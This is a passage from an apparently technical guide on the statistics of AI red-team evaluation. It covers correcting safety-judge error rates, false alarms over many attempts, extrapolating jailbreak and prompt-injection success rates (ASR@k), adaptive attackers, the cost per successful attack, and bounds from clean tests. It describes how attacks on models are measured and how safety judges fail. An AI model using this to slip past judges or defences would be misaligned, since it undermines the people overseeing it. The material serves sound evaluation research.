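The formula gives an impossible negative estimate whenever the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, or because the evaluator used the wrong value for the judge's specificity.

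An observed rate of exactly zero is also a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defects present. On one batch it reported a defect rate of 0%, and no formula can estimate from that what the judge missed. When the observed rate is above zero, the correction can be large. The paper calculates that an observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, but this is only a rough illustration because the paper measured sensitivity per kind of defect instead of per message.

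### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. If n answers have only the judge's label, and people have also labeled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p̄)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p̄² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the human labels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a 95% interval computed from all three terms contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

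Evaluators can also get the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and checked it on 164 labeled pairs, where its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers then applied the correction 10,000 times, each time using a new set of papers drawn at random from the originals and a new sensitivity and specificity drawn from the range that 164 labels allow.

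But if people have to label answers anyway, they could label a random sample and skip the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for comparing the two approaches, and also covers two newer methods. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's failure rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that people labeled. *PPI++* starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets. The fraction is close to zero when the judge's labels carry little information, so a bad judge has little effect on the estimate.

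The table applies the formulas to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that has labeled an unlimited number of answers. Each entry is the number of human labels needed for a given precision, divided by the number needed without the judge.

| True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 0.93 |

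At a failure rate of 20%, the judge saves about four-fifths of the human labeling. At 0.1%, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs over twelve times as many human labels as using no judge, and even PPI++ saves only 7%. A judge can also fail to help at ordinary failure rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

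### When failures are rare

Suppose the same judge labels 100,000 answers from a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, for a total of 1,089. The observed failure rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged answers are harmless.

With exact values for sensitivity and specificity, the correction still works, giving 0.00089/0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result substantially. Using 99.1% instead of 99% gives a corrected rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate, and using 98.9% gives a rate slightly below zero. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here, since using 80% instead of 90% only raises the estimate to 0.11%.

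To estimate a failure rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, an evaluator using a judge would need about 192,000 human labels on harmless answers just to measure the judge's specificity. Without a judge, the evaluator would need about 15,400 human labels on randomly sampled answers for the same precision.

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend has the same problem. The table assumes that the judge labels 100,000 answers with the results above, that people label 100 harmful answers and a varying number of harmless ones, and that the judge performs exactly as expected on the answers people label. The last column shows what the same number of human labels would give if people labeled random answers and found the expected number of failures.

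| Human labels | 95% interval with the judge | 95% interval without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0 to 0.72% | 0.002% to 0.51% |
| 10,100 | 0 to 0.33% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,100 | 0.001% to 0.20% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

All three of the method's intervals contain the true rate of 0.1%, and none contains the misleading 1.09%, but they are much wider than the intervals people could get without the judge. The example also favors the method, because finding 100 harmful answers at this failure rate would take about 100,000 labels. In practice, the harmful answers would have to come from another model or from deliberate attacks, and the judge might not be equally good at spotting those.

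Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit is just as hard. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test for this that allows for errors in the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity, and derived a condition for when it beats human labels alone. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, a limit of 0.2% and a judge with 90% sensitivity, the condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.045%. The judge in the example has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures.

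A better use of the judge is to decide which answers people should read. If people check all 1,089 alarms, they confirm 90 failures, and the judge's specificity no longer affects the estimate. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.09% by the sensitivity gives 0.1%. Measuring sensitivity takes another 100 labels, for a total of roughly 1,200 human labels, and the margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points.

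This estimate depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the true rate is 0.18%. Reading a sample of the answers that passed is of limited help, because finding no failures in even 3,000 of them would still be consistent with a missed-failure rate of 0.1%.

The human labels must also be very accurate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the researchers reviewed 90 labeling assignments by hired workers and agreed with 95% of the decisions. That is good enough for measuring common failures. But if people wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a purely human test of the model above would also give a failure rate of about 1.1%. A second person should therefore at least check every answer that the first calls harmful.

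### Error rates that don't carry over

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even if the new model fails much more or less often. PPI doesn't allow it, because PPI corrects for the judge's average error, which changes with the failure rate.

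However, specificity depends on what the harmless answers look like. A judge may pass every flat refusal but sometimes flag an answer that discusses a dangerous subject responsibly. Suppose the evaluator measures a specificity of 99% on one model, but the next model gives more of these responsible discussions, so the judge's specificity on it is 98.5%. If the new model's true failure rate is 0.1%, correcting with the 99% figure gives an estimate of 0.66%.

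*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether the models' answers were correct. The judge's Youden's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

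| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong answer worse, and the interval still excluded the true value. Only PPI++ found the right winner, and it tripled the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, but a small difference doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied and their values of J were not clearly different, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. These were tests of correctness, so the size of the errors may not apply to safety judges.

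In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a safety judge's specificity depended almost entirely on whether the model refused. They gave four small open models 100 harmless requests in plain language. The judge was meant to detect successful attacks, but it flagged 61% to 70% of the answers even though there were no attacks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported was within one percentage point of the share of answers that weren't refusals.

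Such a judge looks accurate in a test where most harmless answers are refusals, but a specificity measured there would be nearly useless for ordinary conversations. (The section "Reading and comparing published scores" explains why a test needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.) Zhang and colleagues chose not to report attack success rates. They used a separate judge that only detected refusals, and two other AI models agreed with at least 90% of its labels in every group they checked. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the models may make the same mistakes.

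If the evaluator can't measure the judge's error rates on the new model, it may be more realistic to assume limits on them than exact values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds an estimator that uses such limits. In the rare-failure example, if the evaluator knew only that specificity was between 98.5% and 99.5%, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.66%, even with a known sensitivity and no sampling error.

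### False alarms over many attempts

Some tests send each prompt many times and count it as a failure if the judge flags any of the answers, which is how testers measure ASR@k. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model appears to fail on a share 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of prompts within k attempts:

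| Attempts per prompt | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

When the judge's specificity is 99%, the safe model seems to fail on 63% of prompts within 100 attempts. Its average failure rate is still easy to correct, because the judge flags 1% of all answers and subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves zero.

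Correcting the 63% is much harder. If the model really failed 0.1% of the time on every prompt, about 9.5% of prompts would produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts, but the judge would flag 66.5% of prompts, compared with 63.4% for a perfectly safe model. If the judge's specificity were slightly lower, at 98.9%, the perfectly safe model would score 66.9%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity can therefore hide the difference between a safe model and one that an attacker can break on nearly a tenth of prompts.

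The calculation changes if the judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose it always flags harmless answers to 1% of prompts, perhaps because they contain an alarming word, and never flags harmless answers to the rest. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the share of prompts with at least one flag stays at 1% however many attempts the tester makes. If instead 10% of prompts each have a 10% false-alarm rate and the rest have none, the share approaches 10% as attempts increase. For a given average false-alarm rate, differences between prompts can only lower this share, so 63% is the highest of these cases.

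Repeated mistakes are harder to recognize, though. Independent false alarms make a safe model look like model A from the first section, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt. If the judge instead repeats its false alarms on the same prompts, the model looks like model B, which always fails on 1% of prompts, and a developer could waste a lot of time trying to fix its behavior on prompts that were never dangerous. Judging more answers to the same prompts won't reveal the error.

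Repeated mistakes can also lead evaluators to overestimate how well they know the judge's error rate. If people label 100 harmless answers to each of 100 prompts, they have 10,000 labels but only 100 chances to include one of the bad prompts. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none, which would lead them to conclude that the judge never raises a false alarm.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far judges can diverge over many attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no changes to the wording, to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, all three of their scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the results were:

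| Scoring method | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 following written grading instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

The refusal-phrase method counted any answer without certain stock phrases as a success, even if the text was incoherent. If 5% of a model's answers lacked such a phrase, 100 attempts would produce at least one counted success for more than 99% of requests. Elsewhere in the study, the method also repeatedly counted answers that only restated the request as successes. The researchers read 50 answers, and 31 were of this kind.

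The manual figure is rough because the reader used personal judgment without fixed criteria. Still, it suggests that some of the model's failures over many attempts were real, and that the strictest automated method came closest to measuring them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a better idea of how many alarms are false when testers search hard for failures. The researchers ran several kinds of attack on four open models, some with thousands of attempts per request, and had people read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

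They then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers, and accuracy was often close to 50%, the level of random guessing. The judges may do better on ordinary answers, since one judge had already misjudged every harmless answer in the test. But the result suggests that judges make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too, so a vote among several judges offers limited protection.

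The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are actually harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one that is harmful. But if the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same request, ten flagged answers may be no more likely than one to include a harmful answer.

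Having people read the flagged answers works in both cases. If a perfectly safe model were tested on 1,000 prompts with 100 attempts each, a judge with 99% specificity would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and people could read and dismiss them all. Missed failures also matter less over many attempts if the misses are independent, because a judge with 90% sensitivity would miss all of three harmful answers to the same prompt only once in 1,000 times. But a judge that never recognizes a certain kind of harm would miss it on every attempt.

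## Predicting the result of many attempts from a few

When a model refuses a harmful request, an attacker can send the request again. ASR@k, the expected share of prompts on which the attack succeeds at least once in k attempts, measures how much repetition helps. Attackers can often make far more attempts than testers can, so testers try to predict the result of thousands of attempts from a few dozen.

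### From one attempt to k

Suppose prompt i has the same failure probability pᵢ on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts pass without a failure is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over prompts gives

ASR@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Model A from the first section fails 1% of the time on every prompt, so its ASR@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest, so its ASR stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

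These two models give the highest and lowest possible ASR@k for a given average failure rate p̄. Differences between prompts can only lower ASR@k, so it is at most 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ, and it is always at least p̄. An AI model with an average failure rate of 1% per attempt could therefore have an ASR@100 anywhere from 1% to 63%.

The average failure rate is enough to predict the chance of at least one failure if an attacker tries 100 different, randomly chosen prompts once each. That chance is 63% for both models. The distribution matters when an attacker keeps trying to get an answer to one particular request.

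### Estimates that need no assumptions

If a tester has collected t answers to each prompt, and sᵢ of the answers to prompt i failed, the tester can estimate ASR@k for any k up to t. The estimate for prompt i is

1 − (t − sᵢ choose k) / (t choose k),

and the average over prompts estimates ASR@k. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this formula in 2021 for tests of code-writing models, where the same quantity is called pass@k. The fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no failure. With five answers, one failure and k = 2, six of the ten pairs contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.4. It is correct on average, because any k of the t answers are a fair sample of k attempts.

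Putting the observed failure rate into the formula for ASR@k gives 1 − (1 − sᵢ/t)ᵏ, which is too low on average. In the example it gives 0.36. The error can be much larger when k is far above t. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failure in 100 answers. The estimate would then be zero, although the prompt's chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

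The unbiased formula works only up to k = t because t answers contain no group larger than t. Any formula for larger k needs an assumption about the distribution of p, since (1 − p)ᵏ contains powers of p up to pᵏ, and t answers per prompt determine only the first t moments of that distribution. For example, the two populations from the section on test budgets are indistinguishable with two answers per prompt. At 100 attempts, however, the one in which 80% of prompts never fail has an ASR of 20%, and the one in which every prompt sometimes fails has an ASR of 99.7%.

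### Why the average can follow a power law

To predict ASR@k beyond t, a tester has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. Two studies from 2024, one of mathematics problems and one of attacks on AI models, found a regular pattern:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants. This is a power law. When ASR@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of prompts that have not yet failed. If b is 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve that share.

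The pattern is odd because a single prompt's chance of getting through k attempts without failing declines exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If a prompt fails 10% of the time, that chance is 0.9ᵏ, which is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential declines can average out to a power law. After k attempts, almost every prompt with a failure probability well above 1/k has failed. The prompts that remain are mostly those with probabilities around 1/k or lower, so the curve depends on how many prompts lie close to zero. Suppose the density of prompts near zero is C × p^(b − 1). For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), and the share of prompts that have not failed is approximately

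∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b − 1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse: the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density has this form near zero. If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, b is 1 and the share that has not failed is 1/(k + 1). A smaller b means that more prompts are crowded near zero, so ASR@k approaches 100% more slowly.

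They checked the explanation against data from the two earlier studies. One set came from the Pythia family of small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems. The other came from attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Individual problems and prompts followed the exponential pattern, while most of the averages followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on every prompt within the available attempts. It therefore had no cluster of prompts with success rates near zero, and its average attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

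A power law on a fixed benchmark can't continue forever. If the hardest of 159 prompts fails once in 10,000 attempts, the decline becomes exponential again once k is well above 10,000. If some prompts never fail, ASR@k levels off below 100%.

The theory also suggests a better way to estimate b. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured values. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the failure rates of individual prompts and derive b from it. On synthetic data with a known b, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual one, or the same error with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts. These figures are for error in b, not in ASR@k. On real data, they showed only that the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the attempts, and the exponents matched less closely for attacks than for mathematics.

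### SABER and the Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a method for predicting ASR@k, called SABER. It assumes that the failure probabilities follow a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls the shape near zero and plays the same role as b, while β controls how quickly the density falls toward 1. The method has three steps:

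1. Make t attempts on each prompt and count the failures sᵢ.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely, by maximizing the sum over prompts of log[B(sᵢ + α, t − sᵢ + β) / B(α, β)], where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y).
3. Predict ASR@k as 1 − (1 − ASR@t) × (t/k)^α.

The second step avoids the shortcut's mistake by treating a prompt with no observed failures as evidence of a low failure probability rather than zero. The third step extrapolates from the measured ASR@t using a power law. If 70% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%. A tester can also solve the formula for k, the number of attempts. In this example, an attacker would need about 8,800 attempts per prompt to reach 95%.

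Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench prompts, using three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per prompt to find the true values, then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points, but the 12 results in its main table average 1.66.)

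The comparison makes SABER look somewhat better than it should, because the shortcut is a weak baseline. The true ASR@1,000 was also above 87% in 10 of the 12 combinations, which leaves little room for a prediction to be much too low. A small error in ASR can still be a large error in the share of prompts for which every attempt fails. In one case SABER predicted an ASR of 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%, so the predicted share of such prompts was 3.6% and the true share was only 1.3%. The largest error was 6 points, and 9 of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test.

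The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. It can't represent prompts that never fail, because under any Beta distribution ASR@k approaches 100% as k grows. The paper describes an extension that adds a separate share of prompts that never fail, so ASR@k levels off below 100%. But a hundred attempts aren't enough to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000.

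The experiments also show that the more effective attack on one attempt can be the less effective one on many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions imply that one attack method succeeded about 27% of the time on a single attempt and another about 15%. The weaker method had overtaken the stronger by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it reached 93% against 75%. Its α was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the method that started ahead, so fewer of its prompts were nearly impossible to break. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with rapid growth.)

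### Where to spend the attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed fitting a Beta distribution by the same likelihood. They also explain why the straight-line method predicts badly. Its data points all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. At small k, the curve may not yet follow a power law. They also criticize the fit that Schaeffer and colleagues used, because its binning of failure rates puts too many prompts near zero. That fit's predictions were consistently too low at large k, while straight lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

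The main addition is a rule for choosing which prompt to try next. The tester always picks the prompt with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. A prompt that fails a quarter of the time will almost certainly fail within 1,000 attempts, and so will one that fails three-quarters of the time, so measuring the difference between them wastes attempts.

For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the ideal number of attempts on a prompt is proportional to

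√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

The ideal number of attempts for predicting ASR@k is largest for a prompt whose probability p of failing on a single attempt is 1/(2k). To predict ASR@1,000, a prompt that fails once in 2,000 attempts should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one that fails once in 100. A tester doesn't know these probabilities in advance, so the rule is a practical way to approximate the ideal.

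Improving the fitting method seems to increase accuracy more than improving the allocation of attempts. In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues divided 256 attempts among 64 problems and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts. With equal attempts per problem, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the likelihood fit. Choosing the hardest problems reduced the likelihood fit's error to about 0.2. This simulation was unusually favorable to the likelihood fit because the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution.

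The rule helps most when a test has many easy prompts and a few hard ones. If nearly all prompts are hard, as is probably usual for a well-defended model, the rule has few easy ones to drop and spreads attempts almost evenly. A tester who uses the rule also should not report the raw share of failed attempts as the failure rate, because the most vulnerable prompts get the fewest attempts.

SABER uses simulations to compare testing more prompts with making more attempts on each. With 10,000 attempts in total, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. About 10 attempts per prompt are enough only because the method assumes the shape of the distribution.

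### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Developers now publish results for several values of k, the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. The table compares these figures with the rates that several possible distributions of failure probabilities across targets would produce, and extends each to 10,000 attempts.

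| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | Not tested |
| All targets identical | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta(1, 20.3) | 4.7% | 33% | 83% | 99.8% |
| Beta(0.37, 7.5) | 4.7% | 28% | 63% | 93% |
| 63% of targets fail 7.5% of the time, 37% never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 63% of targets fail 7.5% of the time, 37% fail once in 10,000 | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 86% |

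The targets can't be identical, or nearly all of them would have failed within 100 attempts. The Beta(1, 20.3) distribution has the right mean and fits well at 10 attempts, but it predicts a failure rate 20 percentage points too high at 100. A tester who stopped at 10 attempts would not have seen this error. Beta(0.37, 7.5) fits at 1 and 100 attempts but is about 6 points too low at 10, and no Beta distribution matches the rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

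The last two rows fit the published results almost perfectly. They differ only in whether the hardest targets never fail or fail once in 10,000 attempts, which changes the prediction for 10,000 attempts from 63% to 86%. The published figures don't favor either row. Both are simplifications, and many other distributions would fit as well.

Models with nearly the same score on one attempt can differ more after many attempts. According to the developer Simon Willison's description of Anthropic's chart, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 12.6% on one attempt. At 100 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.0% and GPT-5.1 reached 87.8%.

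### What counts as an attempt

All these calculations assume each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks came from a contest in which thousands of people tried to break AI models, and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. The card doesn't specify whether the 100 attempts repeated one attack or used different ones.

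The difference can be enormous. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks for a target, of which one always works and 99 never do. A single attempt with a random attack succeeds 1% of the time. After 100 attempts, the success rate is:

- 1% if the tester picks one attack at random and repeats it
- 63% if the tester picks a new attack at random each time, with repeats allowed
- 100% if the tester tries every attack once

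Results from tests with 100 attempts per target are sometimes given as a success rate per attempt instead of ASR@100. In a separate test of attacks on web-browsing agents, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. That figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded (ASR@100) could be far higher.

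Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. These rates are not directly comparable with the 63% for Claude Opus 4.5, because they come from a different benchmark, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and from far fewer attempts. Anthropic retired the old benchmark because recent Claude models did too well on it to be distinguished by their scores. A fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.5% and 5.5% on the new benchmark.

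If the targets were identical, a rate of 0.2% would grow to 3.0% after 15 attempts, so the published 2.0% suggests that the targets differ somewhat. If both published figures are exact and attempts are independent, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The published figures are rounded, so the real range is wider.

The same card has a clearer example of heterogeneity. In a test of agents that operate a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes came from a single scenario, as with model B. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine would be expected to have at least one success.

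An extra safeguard can improve one measure and worsen the other. On 40 coding scenarios, a program that checks incoming material for planted instructions lowered the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. A difference of three scenarios could easily be chance.

(A judge's false alarms can also inflate an observed ASR@k, as the previous section explained.)

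### Attackers who learn

The automated attacker in these tests adjusts its attacks according to how the model responds, so its attempts are not independent. Let hⱼ be the chance that attempt j succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. For any kind of attacker, the chance of success within k attempts on a target is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ).

The probability that attempt j succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed is hⱼ. If attempts on one target are independent, hⱼ always equals the single-attempt success probability p. If the attacker learns from failed attempts, hⱼ rises. For example, if hⱼ starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Without learning, the chance would be 9.5%.

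Averaged over many targets, the chance of success on the next attempt also tends to fall over time, because the attacker breaks the easiest targets first. Learning by the attacker raises that chance, and the curve alone can't separate the two effects. In coding tests, an adaptive attacker broke Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning 0.3% of the time on one attempt and 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts on identical targets would have reached 45%. The lower rate at 200 attempts could mean that a few targets were much weaker than the rest, and the attacker may still have learned a great deal about those few.

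Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who learn from earlier attempts, and SABER also treats attempts as independent. The accuracy of these methods on repeated random attempts is therefore not evidence that they can predict how well a persistent attacker will do. Anthropic warns in the Claude Opus 4.5 card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably do better than the benchmark suggests.

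Other kinds of dependence help the defender. If a model gives the same answer every time, 100 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A company may also block an account after several suspicious requests. If it blocks accounts after five attempts, ASR@5 may be more relevant than ASR@1,000, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practice on the exact target and risk detection with every attempt.

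### The cost of a success

The number of attempts an attacker makes often depends on the cost. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. On a harder one, the success rate was 4.16% and the average run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either amount, so a success rate below 5% may be less reassuring than it sounds.

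When successes are rare, the estimated cost per success is very uncertain. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, its 95% interval would run from about $43 to $9,000. With no successes, the formula can't be used to estimate a cost. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they gave up, since failing after $10,000 means much more than failing after $2.

If every attempt costs c and a tester makes the same number of attempts on each target, the long-run cost per success is c/p̄, where p̄ is the mean success rate. Models A and B have the same mean, so at $1 per attempt, a success costs $100 on either model. This is the right number for an attacker who tries many targets and doesn't care which ones fail.

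An attacker who wants to break one particular target faces a different cost. The expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/pᵢ, so the expected cost for a randomly chosen target is

c × average of (1/pᵢ).

The expected cost of breaking a given target is still $100 for model A, but it is infinite for model B, because 99% of targets never fail. In a less extreme case, half of the targets fail 1.9% of the time and the other half fail 0.1% of the time. The mean failure rate is again 1% and the cost per success is still $100, but the expected cost of breaking a given target is $526.

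The average of 1/p is often too sensitive to the hardest targets to be useful. Under a Beta distribution, it is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and α was below 1 in 10 of the 12 combinations that Feng, Liu and colleagues fitted. The cost of breaking a stated share of targets is easier to interpret. With the Beta(1, 20.3) distribution, an attacker needs about 20 attempts per target to break half of them and about 183 to break 90%. At $1 per attempt, that is about $20 or $183 per target, although the expected cost of breaking a randomly chosen target is infinite.

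Irregular recommends its cost measure for attackers who can choose among many targets and lose little when an attempt fails. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the route of attack, Irregular considers the chance of success within the first few attempts more important than the cost. Costs may also differ from those in testing, because prices change and a criminal may run the model more cheaply or less efficiently than the testers did.

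## Testing for failures too rare to observe

Predicting the result of many attempts requires observing at least a few failures. Tests for the most serious harms often produce none. Such a *null result* limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

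(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. After 1,000 such tests, the bound is about 0.3%. For a service that answers 10 million queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

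The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could be 0.2% or zero, and the tester can't tell which from the result. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces the 3 with 4.6. One failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the 95% bound only from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

### How much evidence a clean test provides

Often the decision is between two possible rates, such as whether a new model fails half as often as the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower rate. For a clean test of n prompts, it is

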